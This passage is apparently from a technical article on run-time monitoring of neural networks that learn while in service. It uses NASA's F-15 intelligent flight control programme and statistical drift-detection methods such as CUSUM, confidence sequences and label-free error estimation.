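# Run-time monitoring of learning neural networks: error, outputs, training stability, weights and network size as safety signals

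## Networks that keep learning in use, and what a monitor can see

Run-time monitoring means watching a system while it works and raising an alarm when a measured quantity leaves its expected range. It supplements testing for ordinary software. It is more necessary for a neural network that keeps learning in service, because each change takes the network further from the version that engineers tested. The network may have improved or may have learned something dangerous, and engineers cannot tell which from the old test results.

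NASA faced this problem early, in the 2000s, when it flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned in flight. Its engineers published detailed accounts of the networks and the safeguards around them. The same problem arises with any model that its developers keep retraining after release.

### Weights, nodes and learning rules

A neural network consists of simple processing units, called nodes or neurons, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A node multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result goes to other nodes or leaves the network as output. The network's computation therefore depends on its weights and the arrangement of its nodes. Training changes the weights, and sometimes the nodes, to bring the output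 closer to the desired one. A formula called the learning rule determines each change.

*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) distinguishes pre-trained networks from networks that learn online. Engineers freeze the weights of a pre-trained network and load a fixed copy into the aircraft. The same input then gives the same output on every flight, and a tester can work out in advance what that output should be. In a network that learns online, the learning rule keeps changing the weights during use and, in some designs, the number of nodes.

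Nearly all such learning rules share one form, which Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, give as follows:

new parameters = old parameters + learning gain × learning error

The parameters are the weights or other numbers that the system adjusts. The learning error is usually the difference between the sensor measurement and the predicted value calculated from the current parameters. The learning gain sets how much of that error goes into the correction. With a parameter of 2.0, a gain of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, the next value is 2.05. Each such update is called an adaptation step.

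Each step in the formula starts from the result of the one before, so a bad correction carries over into the next calculation. With a low gain, the network may learn too slowly to help a damaged aircraft, which, as Jacklin and colleagues point out, may need useful learning within a few seconds. Raising the gain speeds up learning, but a high gain makes each correction overshoot, and the parameters can swing instead of settling.

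### The F-15 programme

NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes a project to help pilots control and land an aircraft after a major failure or combat damage. Conventional flight controllers are designed for an intact airframe. Mackall and colleagues count at least ten aircraft that suffered major flight control failures over the preceding thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths. The project's test aircraft was an F-15 with canards, an extra pair of movable surfaces ahead of the wings, and no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces.

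*Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes the first of the project's two main designs. That design was built on a pre-trained network that worked like a compact lookup table. The network took the aircraft's speed, its angle to the airflow and the positions of its control surfaces, and supplied its stability and control derivatives, which express how strongly the aircraft responds to, say, a movement of the tail. The controller relied on these derivatives to stabilise the aircraft on 15 flights in spring 1999, and again in 2002, but the network did not learn during flight.

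The learning part was a second network, the Dynamic Cell Structure. A separate algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's actual motion, and the Dynamic Cell Structure learned the difference between those estimates and the pre-trained values. Each of its nodes represents a region of possible inputs, and the network outputs the value associated with the node nearest the current input. Learning shifts the nodes, strengthens or weakens the links between neighbours, and can add new nodes. When the network flew in the summer of 2003, its outputs went to an onboard recorder and the control room but never to the controller, so it could not affect how the aircraft flew. The flights could therefore show what the network learned, but not how the aircraft would handle with it connected. Williams-Hayes used simulation to study handling, and it predicted an improvement in pitch.

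The second design no longer estimated derivatives. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* explains that in this "direct adaptive" approach, the network works to reduce the tracking error without having to identify its cause. The tracking error is the difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model, which is a formula for how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot.

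The network itself was very small by present standards. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, shows the part that handled pitch: seven inputs, seven weights, and an output that is simply the sum of each input times its weight. Its type is known as sigma-pi, for sums of products, although the flown version left out the multiplication of inputs by one another. Roll and yaw had networks of their own. Every 0.0125 seconds the learning rule could change the weights by

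ΔW = −G (U B + L |U| W) dt

where W stands for the weights, U for the error signal, B for the inputs, G for the learning gain and dt for the time step. The first term in the brackets is the general rule again, error times gain, with each weight's share of the correction depending on its input. The second term, scaled by the constant L, pulls the weights back towards zero and so restrains their growth.

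The second design's network did control the aircraft. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that its flights began in early 2006. The network added its own corrections to the controller's roll, pitch and yaw commands, but with what the engineers termed limited authority. They capped the size of the weights and switched learning off for small errors. A floating limiter, a moving window around the network's command, kept that command from moving far in one direction. Whenever the network disengaged, a fallback controller with conventional control laws took over. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, adds that the pilot could disengage the system in three ways and that NASA limited its use to subsonic flight between 15,000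 and 35,000 feet.

The network generally improved pitch control when the engineers simulated damage by changing how the canards responded, but it could worsen handling when they froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Burken and colleagues report that the average pilot rating for precise formation flying with a frozen stabilator went from 4 without the network to 5 with it, on a scale where higher is worse, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. They note that there were too few ratings to be definitive. They also found that learning had made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other. A revised version that flew later did better with frozen surfaces.

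### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Software for civil aircraft has to behave in service as it did in testing. Jacklin and colleagues say this is why many engineers expect learning systems to be hard to certify. They also report a counterargument from another engineer, Santhanam, that a learning program is still deterministic and will do exactly the same thing if it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs.

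That is correct but offers little assurance, because neither condition holds in service. The controller may restart in mid-flight, or a pilot may engage it at any moment, so the starting point varies. The inputs vary with sensor noise and any damage to the aircraft. The starting point matters because most learning rules change the parameters in whichever direction immediately reduces the error. They can stop at a local minimum, a set of values better than all those nearby but worse than the best available. From a different starting point, the same rule might have found the best set. Networks often have more parameters than the aircraft has independent ways of moving, in which case there are usually many local minima.

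Problems can also arise once the controller is flying the aircraft well, because its commands then hardly vary and most of the remaining variation in the measurements is noise. Jacklin and colleagues warn that a rule that estimates the aircraft's characteristics may then fit the noise, and its estimates tend to fall towards zero. A test that stopped as soon as the aircraft flew well would not reach this stage.

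The other obstacle is the number of possible states. Bomben and colleagues reported about 450 combinations of the F-15's cockpit options alone, and they tested a small subset. Starting from any of these combinations, a learning rule that runs 80 times a second can adapt the network up to 4,800 times in a minute, and how the network changes depends on how the pilot flies.

Mackall and colleagues set out the established methods in their June 2002 guidance for NASA. They asked engineers to verify the learning algorithm, the criteria for stopping training, the arrangement of nodes, the training data, the acceptable ranges of output and error, and any mathematical proof that learning is stable. For an error of 1 per cent, they recommended about a hundred training examples per weight. A sample specification for the pre-trained F-15 network allows a maximum error of 15 per cent and an average error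 below 5 per cent. They also asked engineers to check that the weights had not changed while being loaded into the aircraft.

Most of this guidance is written for networks that have finished learning. The check on loaded weights, for instance, does not cover weights that are meant to change in flight. The guidance lists fewer checks for the Dynamic Cell Structure: compare one version of the software with another, inspect graphs of the output, test each module, examine the whole boundary between regions instead of only its corners, and measure how long the network takes to adapt. The executive summary states that the document does not cover online learning comprehensively and that research was still under way. Several of the guidance's checks can still continue after take-off. For example, an acceptable range of output or error is as useful in flight as on the ground, provided that a monitor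 compares the current value with it.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor is a separate process that makes this comparison. It has four parts: a signal it reads from the running system, a reference that represents proper behaviour, a threshold for how far the two may differ (and often for how long), and a response when they differ too much.

Williams-Hayes describes a simple safety monitor in the first F-15 design. It scaled the derivative values from the networks and the estimation algorithm to between 0 and 1, combined them into a checksum for each group, and compared the results with a table of stored values. The monitor tripped if one threshold was exceeded once, or if another was exceeded for a set number of time frames, and the system then disengaged. Waiting for several frames avoids alarming the crew over a momentary glitch but slows the reaction to a real fault.

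In the second design, the learning network ran alone on a single-channel computer, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the four-channel flight control computers. A fault in the network's processor would therefore not disable the checks on the network.

A monitor can raise a false alarm, or it can miss a fault or report it too late. Both kinds of failure occurred on the F-15. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes tests before flight in which engineers inserted a hardover, a rapid and sustained command that drives a control surface towards its limit. The first monitor compared quantities such as acceleration and roll rate with fixed limits. In the pitch test it disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration on to about 10.5 g. The threshold had worked as designed,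 but the detection delay, the time between the start of the improper behaviour and the alarm, was too long. In the roll test the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor raised no alarm. The engineers responded to both results with the floating limiter.

False alarms were a milder problem. *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, a set of project slides by Bosworth, reports that the only safety disengagements in flight followed very aggressive inputs from the pilot, not a fault in the learning. Such an alarm can still do harm, because it removes a network that may be helping and because the switch to the fallback controller can jolt the aircraft. The pilots insisted that no disengagement should change the acceleration by more than 0.5 g sideways or 2 g vertically.

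### Five signals, and the causes behind an alarm

A monitor can track five main quantities in a learning network. Error measures how far the aircraft's behaviour departs from the desired behaviour. The network's output on the F-15 is the correction it adds in roll, pitch or yaw. A bad output shows up before the tracking error grows, because a surface has to move and the aircraft has to respond first. Training stability describes whether successive adaptation steps are settling or swinging ever more widely. The weights store what the network has learned, and Larson and colleagues displayed them in the control room, axis by axis, as moving charts and as numbers. Node count is informative only for networks that can add or remove units, such as the Dynamic Cell Structure, and would have been useless for the sigma-pi network, which has a fixed number of weights.

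Signals nearer the inside of the network may give earlier warning, but they are harder to interpret. A large weight may be a fault or the correction that a damaged aircraft needs, whereas an acceleration of 10 g is dangerous whatever caused it.

A correct alarm does not show what caused it. If the tracking error jumps, the aircraft may be damaged, which is the situation the network was built to handle. The network's proper response can also look abnormal. Bomben and colleagues record that with the left stabilator frozen four degrees from its normal position, the right one moved a further three degrees and each aileron moved more than five and a half. A monitor that used healthy flight as its reference would flag all of these movements.

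A sensor may be wrong instead. Larson's team doubted the measurement of sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side, enough to build in a choice of four sources for it. The learning may also have gone wrong, as in the 2006 oscillations, when errors caused partly by a signal delay drove the weights up. The remedy depends on the cause. Disengaging the network is sensible if it has learned badly, but doing so on a damaged aircraft leaves it under control laws designed for an intact one.

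Engineers had trained the F-15's original network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones, and discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights. When the project resumed, they left the error in place to see whether the learning system would detect it. In 2003 the estimate of one important pitch derivative differed from the pre-trained value by more than 50 per cent. A monitor that used the pre-trained values as its reference could have raised an alarm on an undamaged aircraft because the reference was wrong.

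## Error: measured directly, or estimated when the right answer is unknown

Rising error is the most direct sign that a learning network is performing worse, but whether a monitor can use it depends on how soon the right answer arrives. On an aircraft, the answer arrives within a fraction of a second. In medicine, it may take a year. For many questions people ask a language model, it never arrives, so the monitor has to estimate the error from other evidence.

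### How soon the right answer arrives

Tracking error is available soonest because the controller compares the aircraft's response with the reference model's at every time step. But it depends on the whole loop of pilot, airframe, sensors and network, so a gust of wind can raise it as much as bad learning does.

Prediction error is the difference between the value a network predicts and the value the system later measures. It isolates the network better, but the measured value may itself be wrong. Liu, Cukic and colleagues describe this difficulty in the first F-15 design in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (2006). A lost control surface produces a discrepancy for the Dynamic Cell Structure to learn, but so does a noisy or failed sensor. They therefore filtered the data before it reached the network, separating passing disturbances from real failures by how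 unusual the data were and for how long.

For a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, the error is the share of wrong answers. To measure it, someone has to supply the right answers, called labels. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies and articles, that labels are often unavailable while a system is running. Without labels, engineers watch for shifts in the inputs or predictions.

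A detector that relies on labels can fail when they arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 over 20 steps. A detector set to raise an alarm when precision dropped by more than 5 per cent lagged several steps behind when labels came a week late. With a month's delay, equal to 18 steps, it raised no alarm during the run. Monitors that needed no labels did no better. They checked 22 input features at every step, so they raised occasional alerts by chance, and these were unrelated to the size of the real change.

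### From a stream of errors to an alarm

One wrong answer is weak evidence. A classifier that usually gets 10 per cent of its inputs wrong will now and then make three mistakes in a row, so a monitor has to accumulate errors before it raises an alarm. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The monitor keeps a running score S, which starts at zero, and updates it after every sample:

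S = max(0, S + e − m − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here e is the latest error, m is the usual average error, k is the small rise in error that engineers are willing to ignore, and h is the alarm threshold. The "max" stops S from falling below zero. Without it, a long period of good performance could push S far below zero, and after a fault S would have to climb back to zero before it could approach h.

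Suppose the usual error rate is 0.10, the allowance is 0.05 and the threshold is 3. A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, so each wrong answer raises S by 0.85 and each right answer lowers it by 0.15. At the usual error rate, S falls by 0.05 per sample on average and stays near zero. If the true rate jumps to 0.30, S rises by 0.15 per sample on average and reaches 3 after about 20 samples. Four wrong answers in a row are also enough to trigger the alarm.

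The same settings produce a false alarm every few hundred samples on average, which is far too often for a system that handles thousands of inputs a day. Doubling the threshold to 6 doubles the delay to about 40 samples but spaces false alarms several thousand samples apart. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the gap between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, so a somewhat higher threshold is often worth the extra delay. The allowance determines which changes the rule can detect reliably. In this example, S does not trend upward after a rise from 0.10 to 0.14, so an alarm would come only by chance.

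For a controller, e can be the size of the tracking error. A brief gust then adds to S a few times, while a lasting fault adds to it at every step. A delay of 20 samples may also be acceptable, since it is only a quarter of a second on a system that runs 80 times a second. But these calculations assume that each error is independent of the one before. Tracking errors 0.0125 seconds apart are nearly identical, so a single gust can produce a long run of large errors. Engineers would have to set the threshold from recorded flights.

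It is also hard to choose m when the network keeps learning. If engineers fix m before deployment, the rule compares today's network with the one they tested. If they keep recalculating m from recent errors, a slow decline in performance raises m along with the error, so S never climbs.

The Drift Detection Method, which dates from 2004, finds the usual error rate for itself. After n samples it calculates the overall error rate p and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical size of chance variation in p. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. Two rules then apply:

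warning when p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

drift when p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

At the warning level the system starts storing new samples, and at the drift level it trains a replacement on them. After 1,000 samples with an error rate of 0.10, the standard deviation is about 0.0095, so the warning limit is about 0.119 and the drift limit about 0.128. If the true rate then jumps to 0.30, the warning comes after about 50 more samples and the drift alarm after about 100.

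The method reacts more slowly the longer it runs, because p averages over the whole history. If the same jump comes after 10,000 good samples, the drift alarm takes about 300 samples, against 20 for the cumulative sum. The monitor also compares the error with the limit of three standard deviations after every sample, which makes a false alarm more likely than it would be with a single comparison.

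### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test's stated chance of a false alarm, say 10 per cent, applies to a single run on a sample of fixed size. Each further run is another chance for an extreme result to occur at random. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test, repeated on an endless stream, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the network never changes.

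Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the effect of repeated checking with random data whose true average was 0.6. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on the average that should be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked once, but when they recalculated it after each new value, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10 per cent of the data streams. Splitting the 10 per cent among the checks restores the guarantee but weakens the test. If the first check gets half of the 10 per cent, the second a quarter and so on, later checks get so little that their bounds stop tightening as data accumulate.

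The problem is just as serious for language models. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines systems in which one language model grades another's output, so a change in scores may come from the grader. It applied several tests to streams of observations used to check the grader. A rolling test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of the stable streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from the other. A test designed for continuous checking raised them on 3 per cent and still detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the real changes. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative sum, controlled false alarms after calibration but missed a subtle change in which the grader became more lenient.

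Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method is the origin of many of the current tests. Before deployment, engineers measure the network's error on labelled data and calculate an upper bound, U, on its true value. During use, the monitor calculates a lower bound, L, on the average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

The lower bound L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds over time that have a stated probability of all being correct. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays below a level the engineers choose, however long the monitor runs. In one experiment with 1,000 labelled samples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. For a network with a measured error of 10 per cent, L would have to pass 17.5 per cent to raise an alarm.

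The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones. They counted a 10-point rise in error as harmful, and only the shifted digits consistently caused one, although these arguably looked the least damaged to a human. A monitor that compared only the images could have raised an alarm for all three.

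This protection delays detection, because the test tracks the average error since deployment. If a network has run for 1,000 samples at an error rate of 0.10 and the rate then jumps to 0.30, the average takes another 333 samples to reach 0.15, even if the monitor measures every error exactly. The statistical margin adds to the delay. The test is therefore better suited to lasting decline than to sudden failure. It also assumes that samples are independent, which successive moments of a flight plainly are not.

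*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) detects changes faster by testing whether new errors look like old ones. It ranks each new error among the errors on a set of reference data. If only 3 per cent of the reference errors are larger, the rank is 0.03. As long as nothing has changed, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor then places an imaginary bet that something has changed. One bet in the paper multiplies the stake by 1.5 minus the rank, so a rank of 0.03 multiplies it by 1.47 and a rank of 0.9 by 0.6. When all ranks are equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1.

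The stake therefore does not grow on average unless the errors have changed. If the alarm is raised when the stake has grown a hundredfold, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 0.01. With this bet alone, reaching that level would take twelve ranks of 0.03 in a row, though the actual method spreads its stake over several bets.

Prinster and colleagues compared this approach with tracking the error directly, using the same false-alarm limit of 0.01 for both and 200 runs per dataset. They changed the relationship between inputs and right answers in data on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. The betting tests took an average of 115 to 192 samples to detect the change, while the direct method took 475 to 813.

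A test for any change in the errors would also react to harmless changes, such as an influx of younger patients whose outcomes are easier to predict. To avoid this, *WATCH* estimates how much more common each type of input has become and weights the reference errors to match. In one experiment with the medical spending data, a harmless shift set off the unweighted test but not the weighted one. A second test checks only the inputs. If the error test raises an alarm and the input test does not, this suggests that the relationship between inputs and answers has changed, which helps engineers choose a remedy.

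The method needs labels to calculate the errors. Its guarantee also requires that each new sample may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Sensor readings from an aircraft do not meet this condition, because each reading depends heavily on the one just before it. Prinster and colleagues omitted the condition from the first four versions of their paper. They added it in the fifth, with a counterexample to the original theorem, and state that their experiments are unaffected.

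Every test of this type trades false alarms against delay. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected delay as about ln(1/α)/D, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm and D is the average evidence that each sample provides after a change. With α at 0.01 and D at 0.05, the delay is about 92 samples. Cutting α to 0.0001 only doubles the delay, but halving D also doubles it, so small changes take longer to detect. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise find that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in error is larger.

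### Error bars on the network's own output

NASA's engineers wanted a way to estimate the error in a network's output from within the network, before the aircraft had responded to that output. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (Gupta and Schumann, 2004) presents the Confidence Tool, which calculates an error bar around the network's correction at each moment. If errors are normally distributed, this range should contain the correct value with a probability of 95 per cent.

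The tool takes two inputs: the history of the data on which the network has trained, and the network's current parameters, such as its weights. It treats the weights as uncertain. Many slightly different sets of weights would fit the same data almost equally well, and if these sets give very different outputs for the current input, the output deserves little confidence. In the textbook form of this Bayesian calculation, the variance of the output, which measures its uncertainty, is

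variance = noise variance + gᵀ A⁻¹ g

The noise variance measures the random scatter in the data. The list g shows how much the output would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own. The matrix A describes how sharply the error on past data would rise if the weights moved away from their current values.

For a network with a single weight, the second term is g²/A. If the noise variance is 0.01, g is 2 and A is 100, the total variance is 0.05, and the 95 per cent error bar extends about 0.44 either side of the output. If ten times as much data determines the weight more precisely and raises A to 1,000, the bar shrinks to about 0.23 either side, but it can never shrink below what the noise alone produces.

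Gupta and Schumann ran three simulations of the F-15 in which the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. On the healthy aircraft, the network's correction was small, and the error bar widened during adaptation and then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time, and both the corrections and the error bars were much larger. In the worse case, which was already close to the limit of stability, the output oscillated strongly and the error bar became very wide.

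Gupta, Guenther and colleagues repeated the exercise on NASA's F-15 flight simulator with a failed canard, at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. The bar widened sharply after the failure but was much narrower during the pilot's later commands, although the network was still adapting. They took this as a sign that the network was learning to cope with the failure. A companion abstract, *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, explains that the tools would give the F-15's pilot information on handling, and that an automatic planner could use it on an aircraft without a pilot.

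The width of the bar could also be used to control learning, keeping it on while the bar is wide and switching it off once the bar has stayed narrow for some time, before the network starts to fit noise. But a wide bar cannot serve as an alarm by itself, because the bar widens whenever the aircraft meets a new situation, including those in which the network is about to help. A bar that does not narrow again would be better evidence of trouble.

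A narrow bar also does not show that the network has found the best solution, because the matrix A describes the error only near the current weights. If the network has settled in a local minimum, the bar can be narrow even though a distant set of weights would work far better.

Liu, Cukic and colleagues developed a different measure, the validity index, for the Dynamic Cell Structure. Their earlier paper, *Predicting with Confidence* (2005), presented an improved version of that network and focused on confidence in its predictions. They intended the index for when the network trains on a buffer of stored data instead of on each sample as it arrives. They argue that monitors looking for rapid changes in learning are ineffective for this kind of training.

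The index uses the network's structure, in which each node covers a region of inputs. As the network adapts, the monitor can collect statistics on the errors in each region and attach a measure of confidence to every output from that region. The usual statistical method is to divide the spread of the errors by the square root of the number of samples. With a spread of 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.02 in a region with 100 samples and 0.1 in a region with four. In F-15 simulations, the index identified regions where the network fitted poorly because it had seen little data or had not learned enough.

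The validity index takes little computation and shows where the network is weak and how weak it is there. However, it measures only agreement with the training targets. If the algorithm that estimated the F-15's derivatives made a consistent mistake, the network could reproduce it and still receive a high validity index.

Later work on adaptive controllers kept the Bayesian approach but moved the model outside the network. *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression* describes a monitor that uses data recorded during operation to predict the controller's next command. It detects abnormal behaviour by calculating the probability that the prediction error is within a set limit. The evidence for this monitor, as for the two NASA tools, comes from simulation.

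### Rising error with few labels or none

The simplest substitute for labels is to compare recent inputs with the training data, but this is a poor guide to error and produces many false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested common comparison methods daily for 30 simulated days. With fewer than 200 samples a day, the population stability index, a widely used measure of how much two distributions differ, raised false alarms on nearly all 30 days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, raised few false alarms but missed almost every shift, including a strong one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, gave the best balance between false alarms and missed shifts at 200 samples a day. A correction for repeated testing reduced false alarms further but made the tests less sensitive.

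A better substitute is an estimate of the error itself. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. The second model only has to rank inputs well enough to separate those with the largest errors from those with the smallest, so its predictions need not be accurate. However, it may also fail on unfamiliar data, and there is no firm way to check this without labels.

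*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to networks that keep learning. In test-time adaptation, a deployed network adjusts its own weights to each new batch of inputs, without labels. One such method, TENT, makes the network's predictions more confident. These methods can keep a network accurate as conditions change, but they can also make it collapse and give nearly every input the same answer.

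Their monitor needs no labels from the live stream. It flags every input for which the network's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability the network assigns to its most likely answer, exceeds a threshold. Some flagged answers will be correct, so the monitor subtracts the share of the original labelled data that was flagged despite being answered correctly. If it flags 30 per cent of live inputs, and that share is 8 per cent, the estimated error is at least 22 per cent. The monitor then subtracts a margin for sampling error and compares the result with the alarm limit, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

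The estimate is sound only if the uncertainty signal still separates right answers from wrong ones. Specifically, the share of live inputs that the monitor flags wrongly must not exceed the share it flags wrongly on the labelled data plus the share of live errors that it fails to flag. Schirmer and colleagues found that this condition held in most of their experiments, but they needed labels to check it.

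They tested four adaptation methods, with an allowed false-alarm probability of 20 per cent. When they added severe noise to photographs, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every method. It correctly raised no alarm on clean photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose gradually but stayed within the limit. They also deliberately caused a collapse by making TENT learn far too fast. Within a few steps the network assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

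Treating the network's average uncertainty as its error missed the problem in all but one of the cases in the main comparison. TENT also lowers the network's uncertainty as it learns, so after each adaptation step the monitor runs the updated network on 1,000 stored labelled samples and sets a new flagging threshold. Even so, the uncertainty signal failed for methods that adjust only a network's last layer. For these methods, the distance between an input and the nearest typical example of a class, as the network represents them, worked better.

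A few true labels make a stronger guarantee possible. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label many inputs, then correct its bias with a small number of true labels. Suppose the monitored model's error on the unlabelled inputs is 20 per cent when measured against the second model's labels. On the inputs with true labels, the same measurement gives 15 per cent, but the real error is 22 per cent. The monitor adds the 7-point difference to the 20 per cent and estimates the error at 27 per cent. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise, which delays the alarm.

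Zhang and colleagues tried this with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In one experiment they monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The true average error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530. The choice of second model mattered as much as the method. The alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest model they tried and at about step 450 with the strongest.

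In a similar experiment with images, the error passed the limit at step 600 and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with step 800 when only the true labels were used. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free test never raised an alarm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that test because the image network was fixed, and Schirmer's team had left calibrating their method for fixed networks to future work. Still, it shows that a label-free test can miss a gradual decline that is detectable with one label per step.

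All these delays are long, even though the tests allowed a high chance of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues usually accepted a 25 per cent chance of ever raising one, compared with 1 per cent in the experiments on *WATCH*. Schirmer and colleagues concede that their delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, and suggest a weaker guarantee that limits only how often false alarms occur.

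*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library for evaluating generative AI that already uses this approach. Its monitors can take a weekly batch of outputs with a few human labels and many automatic ones. The library's guarantee is approximate, and each batch must contain enough labels for its average to follow a bell curve, so a team that labels only a handful of outputs a week would not meet that condition.

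### Why low error is not proof of safety

An error measure covers only what its designers include in it. Tracking error on the F-15 did not measure stability margin, which is how much extra delay or amplification the control loop can take before it starts to oscillate. On one flight, tracking improved while that margin fell. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues had to analyse handling separately from the network's confidence. In their simulation of a damaged aircraft with a fully trained network, the effective delay between the pilot's stick movement and the aircraft's response was 0.026 seconds, against 0.005 for the healthy aircraft, and the damping of its pitching motion was much lower. Long delays can lead to pilot-induced oscillation, and the error bar around the network's output can be narrow even when the delay is long.

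Averages can also hide a failure. If a network's error rises from 10 to 60 per cent on a group that makes up 2 per cent of its inputs, its overall error rises by only one percentage point. This is well within the 5-point tolerance that Podkopaev and Ramdas used, so their test would correctly raise no alarm about the average, even though most of the group's answers were wrong. Farran's test, which checks whether a network's predicted probabilities match what happens, also took much longer to detect a change that affected only part of the range of inputs. Engineers can monitor important groups separately, but each group then supplies fewer samples, so detection takes longer.

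Another problem is that the network learns by reducing the same quantity that the monitor measures. On the F-15, low tracking error shows that the learning rule is achieving its goal, but it is weak evidence about anything else. The network may have learned a sound correction, or one that works only for the manoeuvres the pilot is flying. Estimated error has the same problem. TENT reduces the uncertainty that a label-free monitor might use as its signal, so the signal can improve while the answers do not. An independent reference, such as the stored labelled samples in Schirmer's method, offers some protection as long as the network never trains on it, although testing many successive updates against the same samples creates other problems.

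In a control loop, successful learning can also delay the rise in error that would reveal a fault. As damage to an aircraft gets worse, the network can keep the tracking error small by commanding increasingly large movements of the remaining control surfaces. The error starts to rise only when those surfaces approach the end of their travel and little control is left. The growing commands are visible in the network's output much earlier.

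## Output limits, rates of change and trends

A monitor can check a network's output before the aircraft responds, and it doesn't need the correct answer to do so. The simplest check compares the output, or the aircraft's response to it, with a fixed limit. Other checks are based on how fast the output is changing, how long it has been unusual and where it is heading.

### Fixed limits

Larson and colleagues list two sets of fixed limits that the F-15's pilot could choose between. The tighter set allowed a vertical acceleration between −1 and 2.1 g, a sideways acceleration of up to 0.5 g and a roll rate of up to 75 degrees per second. The wider set allowed −2 to 5 g vertically, up to 1 g sideways and a roll rate of up to 300 degrees per second. If any value left its range, the fallback controller took over.

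These limits apply to the aircraft's motion, which lags behind the network's command. A pitch command moves the tail surfaces, which start the nose rotating, and the wings produce more lift only as the nose comes up. In the simulated pitch hardover, the nose was still rotating when the monitor disengaged the network, so the acceleration rose by another 4.5 g.

A lower limit would trigger sooner but leave the pilot too little room to manoeuvre. Even if an earlier alarm halved that overshoot, the limit would have to be 2.75 g to keep the peak below 5 g, and NASA's test manoeuvres included turns at 4 g.

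### The floating limiter

The alternative was to monitor the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) describes an early version, designed at West Virginia University. Its bounds were the signal's running average plus or minus a margin, which was a multiple of the signal's recent standard deviation plus a fixed allowance. This method suits a signal whose normal size is not known in advance, but the bounds widen when the signal becomes more erratic.

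The team considered 36 signals, including tracking errors, network outputs and sums of weights. In simulation none was redundant, since any of them could be the first to reveal a fault. They nevertheless cut the list to six, the tracking error and the network's output in each of roll, pitch and yaw, because a simpler monitor is easier to validate. They also replaced the statistical bounds with a moving window, the floating limiter. Its upper edge at each time step is

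upper edge = min(command + Δ, previous upper edge + R × dt)

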